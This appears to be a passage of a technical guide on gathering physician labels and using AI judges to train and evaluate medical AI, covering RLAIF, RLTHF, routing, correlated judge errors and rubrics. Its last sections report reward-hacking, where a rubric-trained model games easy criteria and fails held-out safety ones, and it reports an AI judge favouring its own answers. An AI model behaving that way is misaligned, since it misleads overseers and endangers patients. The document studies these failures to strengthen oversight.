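| Strength of preference (u) | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
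| 0.5 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 48% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 25% |

If a person chooses A ten times out of ten, the choices hardly distinguish a preference strength of 2 from one of 4, but the decision times differ by a factor of two. For slight preferences, decision time adds little information because it barely changes with preference strength.

To estimate the strength, software scores each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, then divides the sum of the scores by the total decision time. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, this method found the best option more reliably than using the choices alone.

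Because the method divides by total time, interruptions in a clinic can distort its estimates. Suppose a physician chooses A in all ten comparisons and takes 5 seconds over each, which gives 10/50 = 0.2. If a nurse's question adds 100 seconds to one comparison, the estimate falls to 10/150 = 0.07, and a strong preference looks a third as strong. Differences in reading time can also distort the estimate, because the model subtracts a fixed time for reading the options, but a physician needs longer to read a 200-word reply than a 50-word one.

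The 2024 paper acknowledges that the method needs reliable timing and that people's attention can vary. Timing data can also make predictions worse. When He and colleagues added raw logs of clicks, scrolling and pauses to annotators' past decisions, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 45.7% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 49.2% for helpfulness. They note that simpler summaries of the logs might work better. Until someone shows that they do, hospitals should use response time to detect unread cases or overloaded reviewers, but not train on it as a measure of preference.

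### More cases or more experts per case

A hospital that can collect 600 expert judgments could have one expert judge each of 600 cases or three experts judge each of 200. The better choice depends on whether the hospital needs an accurate average or an accurate answer for each case.

For an average, such as the mean quality of an AI system's drafts, more cases are better. Suppose quality varies between cases with a variance of V, and experts' ratings of the same case vary with a variance of E. With n cases and k experts per case, the variance of the estimated average is:

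V / n + E / (nk)

If V and E are both 1, judging 600 cases once gives 1/600 + 1/600 = 0.0033, while judging 200 cases three times gives 1/200 + 1/600 = 0.0067. The hospital would need 400 cases with three experts each to match the first design, which doubles the number of judgments to 1,200. The formula assumes that many experts share the work. If one lenient physician rates all 600 cases, adding cases will not remove the leniency.

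The same reasoning usually applies to training data, since a model can average out errors across similar cases. In the painting study, models predicted the average of five people's ratings much better than any one person's. But the averages used five times as many ratings for the same paintings, so the study doesn't show whether five times as many paintings with one rating each would have worked better.

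Asking several experts about each case makes sense when every answer has to be right, as in a test set or an investigation of a possible injury. If experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. If they are each right only 55% of the time, a majority of three is right 57% of the time and a majority of five 59%, so adding experts is a poor use of their time on questions that split them almost evenly.

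A hospital can get the accuracy of three experts with fewer judgments by asking two first and calling a third only if they disagree. At 80% accuracy, two experts agree 68% of the time, so each case needs 2.32 judgments on average. For 300 cases, that is 696 judgments instead of 900. Breast screening and the *ProMedical* project use versions of this method. It works less well if the experts do not judge independently.

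Majority voting is the wrong rule for deciding whether a rare danger is present. If one of three physicians notices that a drug in the draft conflicts with the patient's kidney disease, the other two may have missed it. Any report of serious harm should lead to a closer look, even if most of the experts didn't report it.

A team that mostly uses one expert per case should still give some cases to more than one, or it cannot measure disagreement. With 600 judgments, it could cover 480 cases once and 60 cases twice. If the two experts agreed on 75% of the 60 shared cases, the true agreement rate would probably be between 64% and 86%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem with the instructions.

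### Telling noise from real disagreement

Experts may also disagree with themselves. If an expert chooses reply A with probability p each time, the chance of making the same choice on two separate occasions is:

p² + (1 − p)²

Under the Bradley-Terry model, repeat agreement is 91% for a reward gap of 3, 61% for a gap of 1, and 50%, the same as chance, for a gap of 0.1. Low repeat agreement on slight preferences therefore doesn't show that an expert is careless.

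Asking experts the same question twice also helps explain why they disagree with each other. If experts share standards and differ only through random noise, two of them should agree about as often as one expert agrees with their own earlier answers. Suppose physicians repeat their own choices 85% of the time but agree with each other only 65% of the time. The gap means they have different standards, and asking more physicians will measure the disagreement but not resolve it. A hospital can check for such a gap by repeating about 50 comparisons after several weeks, when the experts are unlikely to remember their answers.

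He and colleagues did not run such a repeat test, but they found signs of stable personal habits. Annotators differed from the majority on 20% to 23% of items. Among the ten who judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, those who often called replies equal in one task tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.73). Other differences were hard to predict. When an annotator differed from the majority, the models predicted the annotator's answer 36% to 37% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

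Disagreement among medical experts can also be more than noise, as a 2026 study of mental-health experts found. For example, two psychiatrists could agree on every fact about a patient in distress but disagree on whether a reply should begin with a crisis line or with a question that keeps the patient talking.

Hospitals should settle factual disagreements, such as whether a dose is safe, by checking the evidence. For disagreements about good practice, they can either choose a policy, preferably after hearing the reasons on each side, or let the system follow different standards in different clinics.

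In either case, the hospital should store every expert's answer, not just the majority's. If two of three experts prefer reply A, training can use a target probability of 67% instead of 100%. The penalty is −0.67 ln p − 0.33 ln(1 − p), which is smallest when the model's prediction p is also 67%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.7. Recording only that A won would push the model toward a larger gap than the experts' answers support.

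### Matching the format to the purpose

The times in the table come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the formats by speed. The recommended uses are based on both the measurements and the reasoning above.

| Format | Best suited to | Measured time | Who provided the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Urgent approval and audits for serious errors | About 30 seconds per woman's mammograms | Experts: screening specialists |
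| Rating | Tracking quality over time | 10 seconds per caption, 27 per painting | Lay people |
| Comparison | Training on tone and other qualities without a single right answer | 10 seconds for captions, 11 for paintings, 7 minutes for long answers | Lay people and annotators not described as experts |
| Comparison on several criteria | Test sets for medical answers | About 30 minutes | Experts: physicians |
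| Picking one or ranking | Short items that people can take in at a glance | 6.5 seconds to pick from four words, 17 to rank them | Lay people |
| Marked passages | Long drafts with several faults | 7.6 minutes for two long answers, including a comparison | Annotators not described as experts |
| Correction | Text that a clinician has to send or sign anyway | Median of 2.6 minutes per reply to a patient | Experts: clinicians |
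| Spoken reason | Disputed cases and unclear standards | About 5 minutes, after a 1-minute judgment | Professional annotators without stated medical expertise |

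## Letting AI judges label the easier cases

Many comparisons don't need a physician. For example, an AI judge can detect when a draft reply doesn't address the patient's question. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI comparison at under a cent.

Training on AI feedback follows the same steps as training on human feedback, except that an AI judge picks the better reply. Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing the probability that people prefer one reply to another with the probability that the AI judge does. The result therefore depends on how closely the judge's preferences match people's.

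The AI company Anthropic introduced the approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. People write a set of principles, for example that answers should be truthful. A model criticizes and revises its own answers according to these principles, and developers train it on the revisions. An AI judge then uses the same principles to compare thousands of pairs of answers in place of people, and developers train a reward model on its choices.

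### Where AI feedback matched human feedback

The best early evidence for AI feedback comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023). For each of three tasks (summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless answers), the researchers trained one model on existing human comparisons and another on comparisons by an AI judge. The judge saw each pair twice, once in each order, because language models tend to favor a particular position. The researchers averaged the two answers and kept the result as a probability, such as 60% for the first reply.

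People then evaluated the trained models. The first two rows give the share of comparisons in which they preferred the trained model to the starting model, and the last row gives the share of answers they considered harmless.

| Task | Trained on AI feedback | Trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless answers | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. When people compared the two trained models directly, they had no clear preference. When the judge was no larger than the model in training, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

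Lee and colleagues also tried training on AI and human comparisons together, but this did no better than training on human comparisons alone. They thought other ways of combining the two might work better.

None of these tasks required professional knowledge. Judging whether a summary matches a Reddit post takes only careful reading, so an AI judge can plausibly replace a layperson. But a physician who notices that a suggested drug is dangerous for a patient with kidney disease adds knowledge an AI judge may lack. Lambert reports that later research, which tested a wider range of skills, favored sending a set of difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI.

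Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Noise partly cancels out as labels accumulate, but bias does not. If an AI judge always prefers the longer of two good replies, the drafting model will learn to write long replies, even from a million labels. Physicians can share a bias too, as when the clinicians all referred patients instead of prescribing an unfamiliar drug.

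### How RLTHF divides the work

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a detailed method for finding the labels that an AI judge probably got wrong. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. In a hospital, it would work as follows:

1. An AI judge labels every pair of replies, using written criteria and perhaps a few examples.
2. Developers train a reward model on these labels.
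3. For each pair, software subtracts the reward of the reply that the judge rejected from the reward of the reply it chose. It ranks the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means the reward model strongly agrees with the judge's label.
4. Software reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, without asking anyone.
5. Experts label a batch of doubtful pairs, starting next to the reversed ones.
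6. Developers train a new reward model on the experts' labels and the AI labels that the old model agreed with. The cycle then returns to step 3.

A reward model learns general patterns, so its scores can contradict some of the labels it was trained on. If the judge usually prefers replies that answer the patient's question but occasionally picks one that doesn't, the model will learn the usual pattern and give the exceptions a negative gap.

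The table uses invented gaps to show what happens to four pairs. Software sets the cutoffs by finding where the ranked gaps start to change sharply. If the gaps fall from their highest values and level off at +4, the software reverses the labels of pairs with gaps below −4.

| Gap | Treatment in this round |
|---|---|
| +5 | Keep the AI label for training |
| +0.5 | Leave the pair out for now |
| −3 | Ask an expert |
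| −6 | Reverse the AI label |

In step 6, the researchers counted each human label four times so that the much more numerous AI labels would not drown out the human ones. They also left out many pairs in the middle of the ranking, where AI labels were less reliable, and added more of them back as the reward model improved.

In one test, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy on chatbot replies only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Adding human labels without the extra weight or filtering gave 75.8%, and the full method gave 87.7%. A hospital that simply mixed a few expert labels into a large set of AI labels might therefore gain almost no accuracy.

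Reversing labels automatically is the riskiest step for medical use. Suppose the judge usually picks short replies but correctly picks a longer one because it warns about a drug interaction. The reward model might treat this label as an exception and reverse it. Experts should check a random sample of the reversed labels and every one that concerns serious harm.

### Whose labels counted as human

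Xu and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets, one of chatbot replies and one of Reddit summaries. They report that it matched the quality of full human labeling with 6% of the human labels for the replies and 7% for the summaries. On new pairs, the reward model's accuracy was 89.6% for replies and 88.0% for summaries. The initial accuracy of the AI judge, GPT-4o, was 74.7% for replies and 78.8% for summaries.

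When the method called for a human label in these experiments, software looked it up in the dataset instead of asking a person. The researchers believed that the datasets contained many mistakes, so they had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that differed from its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels for chatbot replies and 20% of those for summaries, so the "human" label was often the opposite of what a person had chosen.

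The changes may have corrected more mistakes than they introduced. The table shows how often a model trained with DPO beat the starting model, according to another AI judge.

| Labels used for training | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus randomly chosen human labels (altered) | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
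| All human labels, altered | 55.7% | 60.2% |

However, the alterations also made the test easier for RLTHF, which relies on a reward model's predictions, because they removed many of the choices that are hard for a reward model to predict. Making them also required every human label in the dataset, which a hospital trying to collect only 6% would not have. Real physicians would be less consistent, particularly on the doubtful pairs that the method sends them. The experiment supports choosing labels this way rather than at random, but it doesn't show that 6% or 7% would be enough in medicine.

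Even 6% of the 161,000 chatbot pairs is about 9,700 labels, which would take over 320 hours at 2 minutes each. The researchers concentrated these labels on a quarter of the dataset, covering about 24% of the pairs in it, and then used the final reward model to label the rest.

### Why 700 labels cannot correct 2,000 errors

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and gets 2,000 wrong, and experts have time to label 700. The table shows how many errors they could correct directly.

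| Pairs the experts see | Errors corrected | Errors left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 at random | 140 | 1,860 | 81.4% |
| 700, half of them errors | 350 | 1,650 | 83.5% |
| 700, all of them errors | 700 | 1,300 | 87.0% |

Even if every pair selected for expert review is mislabeled, 1,300 errors remain. If only half are mislabeled, reaching 90% accuracy requires the method to correct another 650 errors that no expert sees, without making correct labels wrong.

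This can work if the errors follow a pattern. If the judge often prefers replies that recommend an unnecessary visit, a few hundred corrections can teach the reward model to stop rewarding them. It won't work for 1,300 unrelated mistakes, such as wrong doses of hundreds of different drugs, because a correction about one drug teaches the model little about another.

Xu and colleagues measured accuracy on new pairs that nobody had corrected, so their results must come from generalization. But the altered labels probably made generalizing easier. A hospital can test whether corrections generalize on its own data by having experts label a few hundred random pairs and keeping them out of training. If the reward model's accuracy on these pairs doesn't rise after each round, the model isn't generalizing from the corrections.

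### Learned routing

RLTHF finds doubtful labels after the AI judge has made them. HyPER, a learned router from a 2025 paper by Miranda and colleagues, instead predicts which comparisons need a human label.

A hospital could train a router on pairs that both experts and the AI judge have labeled. Suppose the judge is wrong on 3% of 6,000 pairs about appointments, 12% of 3,000 about symptoms and 30% of 1,000 about drugs, for a total of 840 errors. Seven hundred expert labels would correct about 59 errors if spread at random and 210 if all went to pairs about drugs. A router can use more detail than the topic, but it needs enough pairs with both labels, so it saves time only on a large project.

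*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a version for labeling in online retail that routes each case in one of three ways. A language model labels easy cases immediately and reasons at length about those where reasoning is likely to help. People label the cases where neither approach seems reliable, and their answers help to improve the instructions and the router. A retailer can start with a fixed budget for human review instead of waiting for a large test set. The evaluation counted every human label as correct, which would be a bigger assumption in medicine than in product labeling.

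A simpler rule sends experts only the pairs that the judge is unsure about. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) mentions a method of this kind that guarantees a target rate of agreement with people. A hospital could check a confidence cutoff by having experts label 300 random pairs above it. If they disagreed with the judge on 15, the observed agreement would be 95%, and the hospital could be 95% confident that the true rate was at least about 92%. If the rate is too low, the hospital should raise the cutoff and test again on fresh pairs.

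Expert labels can also help an AI judge without training it. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), developers gave the AI judges each new pair along with up to eight labeled examples retrieved from a trusted set. A hospital could use its experts' hardest decisions as examples. When a guideline changes, the hospital could replace the affected examples the same day.

### Whose preferences get the expert labels

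A router that corrects the most errors overall may still serve some people badly. For example, an AI judge might predict the preferences of family physicians well but those of palliative care nurses poorly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a limited number of human labels among people with different preferences.

Their method first estimates how wrong each AI label is likely to be. Let p be the AI's predicted chance that a person prefers reply A, and let m be the average prediction of three other models. The expected squared error is:

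m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p²

If p and m are both 90%, the expected error is 0.09. If m is instead 30%, the error is 0.57, so the method is much more likely to ask the person. The method then gives more weight to people whose preferences the labels currently represent poorly, and to any group the developers choose to favor. At the main setting, a small improvement for someone with a label-quality score of 77% counts about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 87%.

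With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the method achieved 75–86% of the improvement that came from replacing all the AI labels with correct ones, compared with 50–59% for the best alternative. However, the improvement was small, apparently one or two points on a 100-point scale. The "human" labels were synthetic preferences of invented people, so the experiment could not show how well the method handles real disagreement.

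Thirteen real people ranked some of the trained models' answers by how well they suited these invented people. The average rank was about the same for the model with 20% correct labels as for the one with 100%, but the model with 100% came first more often, in 38% of rankings compared with 27% for the other.

In an early test, doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the people gave them over a third of the human labels. Their label quality rose by 9 to 10 points, while the average for everyone fell. After training, though, changing how much weight people received moved each measure by at most 0.13 points in the two datasets where the researchers checked this. Better selection of comparisons made a larger difference. A hospital should still measure results separately for each department and patient group, since the groups that an AI judge labels least accurately may also be too small to affect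 the average.

### Errors of AI judges in medicine

The *ProMedical* project used GPT-4.1 to judge whether medical answers met specific criteria. Geng and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human experts 93.2% of the time. They also analyzed its errors before experts corrected them, but their account of those errors is contradictory.

They define a false positive as a sound answer that the judge marks as a violation, and a false negative as a violation that it misses. By these definitions, the judge was usually too strict when it erred, since 64% of its errors were false positives. Yet they conclude that it was too lenient about safety, and attribute the largest group of false positives to overly permissive criteria for medical risks. Overly permissive criteria should instead lead to false negatives.

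If the definitions are right and the error shares apply to the 6.8% of decisions on which the judge and experts disagreed, about 23 of every 1,000 decisions were missed violations. If "false positive" instead meant passing an answer that should have failed, the figure would be about 44. The definition also affects the remedy, because experts should recheck rejected answers if the judge is too strict and approved answers if it is too lenient. Hospitals should therefore record how many answers were wrongly approved and how many were wrongly rejected, not just label the errors with terms like "false positive".

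Some of the other causes are clearer. The judge got specialized medical definitions wrong (17% of errors) and handled disclaimers inconsistently (10%). Experts could correct both by writing better instructions, which would take much less time than relabeling every affected answer.

A high average accuracy can also hide poor judgments about safety. On the project's test set, GPT-5 picked the answer that physicians preferred about 92% of the time for medical quality and for extra merits such as empathy, but only 77% of the time for safety. Safety made up just 230 of the 5,505 comparisons, so GPT-5's overall accuracy was still 91%. In a separate test, GPT-5 missed 26% of safety violations, and 21% of its warnings were false alarms.

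GPT-5 is no longer current, and newer models may do better. Geng and colleagues' own, much smaller reward model missed 13% of violations, but it had an advantage because the developers had built its training data and the test by the same process. A hospital should measure any judge's safety errors separately, on enough dangerous answers to give a reliable figure.

### When two AI judges make the same mistake

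A second AI judge can help find the first one's errors, but only if it doesn't make the same ones. If each judge has an error rate of e and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong about the same pair is:

e² + ρe(1 − e)

The table applies this to 10,000 pairs, with each judge wrong about 10% of them. Experts label every pair on which the judges disagree.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 |
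|---|---|---|
| Pairs sent to experts | 1,800 | 1,350 |
| Errors that both judges make | 100 | 325 |

When the AI judges' errors are correlated, the experts have a quarter less work, so the system appears to be doing better. But more than three times as many errors remain unseen by any expert.

A correlation of 0.25 between the judges' errors is realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found this value when two language models judged the same claims, and 13.3% of the false claims were wrongly accepted by both models. Judging from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers reduced that share to 9.1%. The improvement came from greater accuracy, since the errors were at least as strongly correlated as before. The correlation may be higher when one model judges another's output.

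More capable models make fewer errors, but a second model is less likely to catch those that remain, because capable models' errors are more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

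Using another kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing its uncertain cases to them brought little improvement. Some of these shared "errors" may have come from the human raters, who disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

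The judge can also make the same errors as the drafting model. If both models wrongly treat a drug as safe in pregnancy, the judge will approve the draft's advice and training will reinforce it. Language models also tend to rate their own answers higher, as Lambert notes, so the judge should at least be a different model from the one that writes the drafts. Checks that don't rely on a language model, such as looking up a dose in a drug database, are more likely to catch errors that both models make. Experts should also audit a random sample of pairs on which the AI judges agree.

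### Correcting an AI judge's average score

An AI judge that makes many errors can still help measure a system's average quality, as long as experts judge a random sample of the same outputs. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

corrected average = AI's average on all outputs − (AI's average − experts' average, both on the shared sample)

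Suppose an AI judge approves 90% of 10,000 draft replies. Experts review a random 300 of them and approve 246, or 82%. The AI judge approved 264 of the same 300, or 88%, so its approval rate was 6 percentage points too high. The corrected approval rate for all 10,000 drafts is 90 − 6 = 84%. This is higher than the experts' 82% because the AI judge approved 88% of the sample but 90% of all the drafts, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly worse drafts.

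The precision depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. The variance of the corrected average is:

p(1 − p)/n + D/m

Here p is the AI's approval rate on all n outputs, m is the number of those outputs that experts also judged, and D is the variance of the difference between the AI's and the experts' verdicts on the same output. Suppose the AI approved 24 drafts that the experts rejected and rejected 6 that they approved. The margin of error is then about 3.6 percentage points. Without the AI, experts would need to review roughly 400 to 450 drafts for the same precision, so using the AI judge saves them 100 to 150 reviews.

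A poor judge makes the estimate worse. If it disagreed with the experts on 30% of the sample instead of 10%, the margin would grow to about 6 points, compared with about 4 from the experts alone. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving the AI judge a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

corrected average = experts' average + λ × (AI's average on all outputs − AI's average on the shared sample)

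With λ = 1, this gives 82 + (90 − 88) = 84%, as before. With λ = 0, the AI judge's labels have no effect. Software estimates the best weight from the data, and with a large enough sample the result is at least as precise as one from the experts alone.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites research in which the correction performed poorly with very few labels, sometimes worse than ignoring the AI. Its software therefore requires at least 15 labeled items. Fifteen is still far too few to rule out serious errors, because even if reviewers found none, the upper 95% bound on the rate of serious errors would be 18%.

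The correction applies to the average, so it cannot identify which drafts the judge got wrong. Ding and colleagues adapted the idea to training, using human labels to adjust the AI labels for other comparisons. Average results stayed about the same, but results improved for the people whose preferences the model predicted worst.

The experts' sample has to be random, as in an audit of live outputs, so a hospital cannot use the labels that RLTHF or a router collects. A hospital that can collect 700 expert labels could use 400 for training, on doubtful pairs, and 300 for measurement, on random outputs. It should draw a new random sample whenever the AI judge or the drafting model changes.

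## Turning expert judgments into criteria that can be reused

Experts can also improve an AI judge by telling it what to look for. For example, if a physician writes that replies about unexplained nausea should ask about pregnancy, the judge can apply that criterion to every later draft, whereas correcting a single draft fixes only that draft.

### How a rubric becomes a score

The table is an invented rubric for the earlier message about nausea from a woman taking an acid reflux drug.

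| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the patient could be pregnant | +8 |
| Says which symptoms need care the same day | +6 |
| Asks when the nausea began | +4 |
| Uses plain language | +2 |
| Tells the patient to stop a prescribed drug without asking a clinician | −8 |

The judge decides whether each statement is true of the draft. A common formula, which Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) use in *CLR-voyance* with weights from −10 to +10, is:

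score = points for all true statements / sum of the positive points

Scores below zero count as zero. A draft that does everything it should except ask about pregnancy scores (6 + 4 + 2) / 20 = 60%. If it also tells the patient to stop the drug, it scores (12 − 8) / 20 = 20%. A short reply that asks about pregnancy in plain language but does nothing else scores 50%, less than the 60% draft, which left out the most important question.

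### HealthBench

Most later work on medical rubrics builds on HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and involved 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that AI models generated most of the conversations.

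The 48,562 criteria average only 9.7 per conversation across the 5,000 conversations, but the total probably counts a criterion once even if several conversations share it. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 14% of HealthBench's criteria are reusable across cases. If that means 14% of the entries in the 5,000 rubrics, the rubrics contain about 48,562 / 0.86 ≈ 56,500 entries, or 11.3 per conversation, which fits the median.

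An AI judge, GPT-4.1, applies the criteria. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) cites a validation on 60,896 examples in which GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven themes.

### How ClinAlign turned 7,034 cases into 119 principles

Because most HealthBench criteria fit only one conversation, they cannot be applied directly to a new patient's message. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, tried to solve this problem with 111 physicians:

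1. GPT-5.1 selected 7,034 medical questions from 103,575 public chatbot queries, each with two answers.
2. Physicians labeled each pair three times, independently, and the majority decided which answer was better.
3. GPT-5.1 used the question, both answers and the physicians' choice to draft a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria.
4. One physician suggested revisions and another checked them. They repeated this until both agreed, which took at most three rounds.
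5. The researchers grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 general principles, organized by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task.
6. For 16,872 more questions, GPT-5.1 found the relevant principles and turned them into rubrics, with no new case-by-case work by physicians.

One principle applies when only an examination or test can resolve an uncertainty. The reply should then state its limits, avoid a definite diagnosis or dose, and suggest a low-risk way to find out more.

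Physicians were unanimous on 55% of the pairs. They agreed with the original users' choices only 60–64% of the time, so the users' choices would have been a poor substitute for theirs.

The researchers then trained a small model by reinforcement learning, with an AI judge scoring its answers against the rubrics. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult cases, and the last two columns come from another medical benchmark.

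| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| AI drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Based on principles, same questions | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Based on principles, 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

With the last set of rubrics, a larger model improved from 46.8 to 59.5 on HealthBench and from 15.0 to 33.4 on the Hard subset.

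The AI drafts produced 16 points of the small model's 22-point gain on HealthBench Hard. These drafts already used physicians' choice of the better answer, so this gain also drew on their judgment. Physicians' revisions added 1.7 points on HealthBench Hard and 4.1 on the full benchmark, but the safety score fell by 3.6. These results suggest that a hospital short of expert time should test whether revising every draft is worthwhile.

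The benefit of the extra questions is harder to interpret. Lyu and colleagues write that training usually stopped improving within 20 steps, with a batch size of 64. If each batch contained 64 questions, 20 steps would cover 1,280 questions, fewer than a fifth of the original 7,034. However, in a separate experiment with a fixed computing budget, results improved steadily between 1,000 and 20,000 questions, so the batch size may not refer to the number of questions.

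General principles also have to be relevant to the case. Yang and colleagues condensed HealthBench's criteria for one type of task into 29 reusable ones. GPT-5 scored 0.486 out of 1 on those tasks when its instructions included all 29 criteria, and 0.597 when software included only the relevant ones.

### Was the physicians' work really that cheap?

Lyu and colleagues report that the physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80. Their time averaged 5.4 minutes per question, but each question needed at least five passes by a physician: three to choose an answer, one to revise the rubric and one to check it. Rubrics went through 1.34 rounds of revision and checking on average, so each question took about 5.7 passes, at 57 seconds each.

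ClinAlign's 632 hours work out to about 57 seconds per pass, enough time for a physician to read about 230 words at 240 words a minute. Many chatbot answers are longer than that, and choosing between two requires reading both. *ProMedical*'s physicians needed about 30 minutes per comparison. The ClinAlign physicians may have skimmed, or the 632 hours may leave out some of the work. At a more cautious 5 minutes per pass, the project would have taken about 3,300 hours.

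The estimate for ClinConsensus, a set of 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each, may be wrong in the other direction. Zheng and colleagues report 8 to 16 physician-hours to write each case and its rubric, plus 2 to 4 hours for review, for a total of roughly 35,000 to 40,000 hours. They put the cost at about 1.6 million yuan, which would be only 40 to 46 yuan (about $6) an hour. Either the estimate of hours is too high or the estimate of cost is too low, so a hospital should time a pilot before setting a budget.

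### One set of annotations, three uses

Nagar and colleagues saved expert time by using the same annotations for several purposes. An AI model with access to the whole record of a hospital stay wrote questions about decisions partway through it, with a rubric for each question. Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family physicians compared models' answers without knowing which model had written them, revised the criteria, and graded answers against the revised rubrics. The researchers used these annotations:

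- As examples in the instructions for the AI models that write rubrics and grade answers.
- To test which AI judges agree with physicians.
- To compare their own model with others.

Adding five examples barely improved the judges' agreement with the physicians, which stayed at 76.7% for one judge and rose from 77.3% to 77.7% for another. Testing the judges was more useful because it showed that GPT-5 chose its own answers over the new model's every time.

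The surgeons preferred the new model to GPT-5 in 86% of comparisons, but the family physicians did so in only 48%. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers, while the family physicians wanted the answer first and fewer tests. A hospital should therefore consider separate criteria for different specialties. It should also test a judge on different cases from those it was given as examples, or the judge will look better than it is.

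### Writing, testing, revising and retiring criteria

Published projects give more detail about writing and testing criteria than about retiring them, so the later steps below are mostly recommendations.

1. **Write.** Each criterion should ask for one thing that a judge can answer with yes or no. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) recommends using values from the patient's record, such as a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL, instead of asking whether the answer mentions creatinine. For dangerous decisions, it adds a criterion that checks for the absence of a harmful recommendation. Vague criteria can lead raters to fall back on general impressions, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes. The author should also record the guideline behind each criterion and a date for reviewing it.
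2. **Test.** Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had clinicians choose the best and worst of several AI-written notes, then write a rubric. An AI judge scored both notes three times. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics (53%) passed.
3. **Revise.** Clinicians and the AI judge should score the same outputs separately, then the team should examine where they disagree. Vatanparvar and colleagues used such disagreements to find and fix ambiguous criteria.
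4. **Retire.** A criterion should go when its guideline no longer applies or when judges cannot apply it consistently. If nearly every output meets it, it no longer helps to compare systems. In the study by Shah and colleagues, the median score rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions of the software, and at least a quarter of the scores reached 100%. Safety criteria should stay even then, because a later version may make an old mistake again.

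A named physician in each specialty should be responsible for its criteria, and a second physician who did not write them should approve every change to their meaning. A pharmacist should also approve changes that concern drugs. Engineers can propose clearer wording but should not approve it, since they have an interest in higher scores. Before a change takes effect, the team should score a fixed set of old outputs with both the current and revised criteria to see which verdicts change.

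### When physicians start from an AI draft

Physicians who revise an AI-drafted rubric may accept criteria they would never have written. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this anchoring with 410 online workers who labeled excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw AI suggestions often adopted them and worked no faster. The AI also appeared more accurate when it was evaluated against the resulting labels. Physicians know their subject better than these workers did, but some also change little of what the AI drafts. In the study by Nagar and colleagues, the surgeons marked about 17% of the AI's criteria as unsuitable and reworded 3.4%, while the family physicians rejected 6% and reworded none. The family physicians may have seen better drafts, or they may have deferred to the AI.

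A hospital can reduce anchoring by asking physicians to write the two or three most important criteria before they see the AI's draft. It can also plant a few wrong criteria to check whether physicians remove them, and have physicians write a tenth of the rubrics from scratch for comparison. ClinAlign had some protection against anchoring because its physicians chose the better answer before the AI drafted any criteria.

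### Models that satisfy the list and miss the point

A model trained on a rubric can score points on easy criteria and neglect the one that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model whose HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 after such training. Its score on physician-written criteria held out of training, such as whether it stated an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both held-out criteria for that case.

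Making the answers 42% shorter did not solve the problem, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on length corrections like the one *InclusionMed* (2026) describes for HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinicians' queries.

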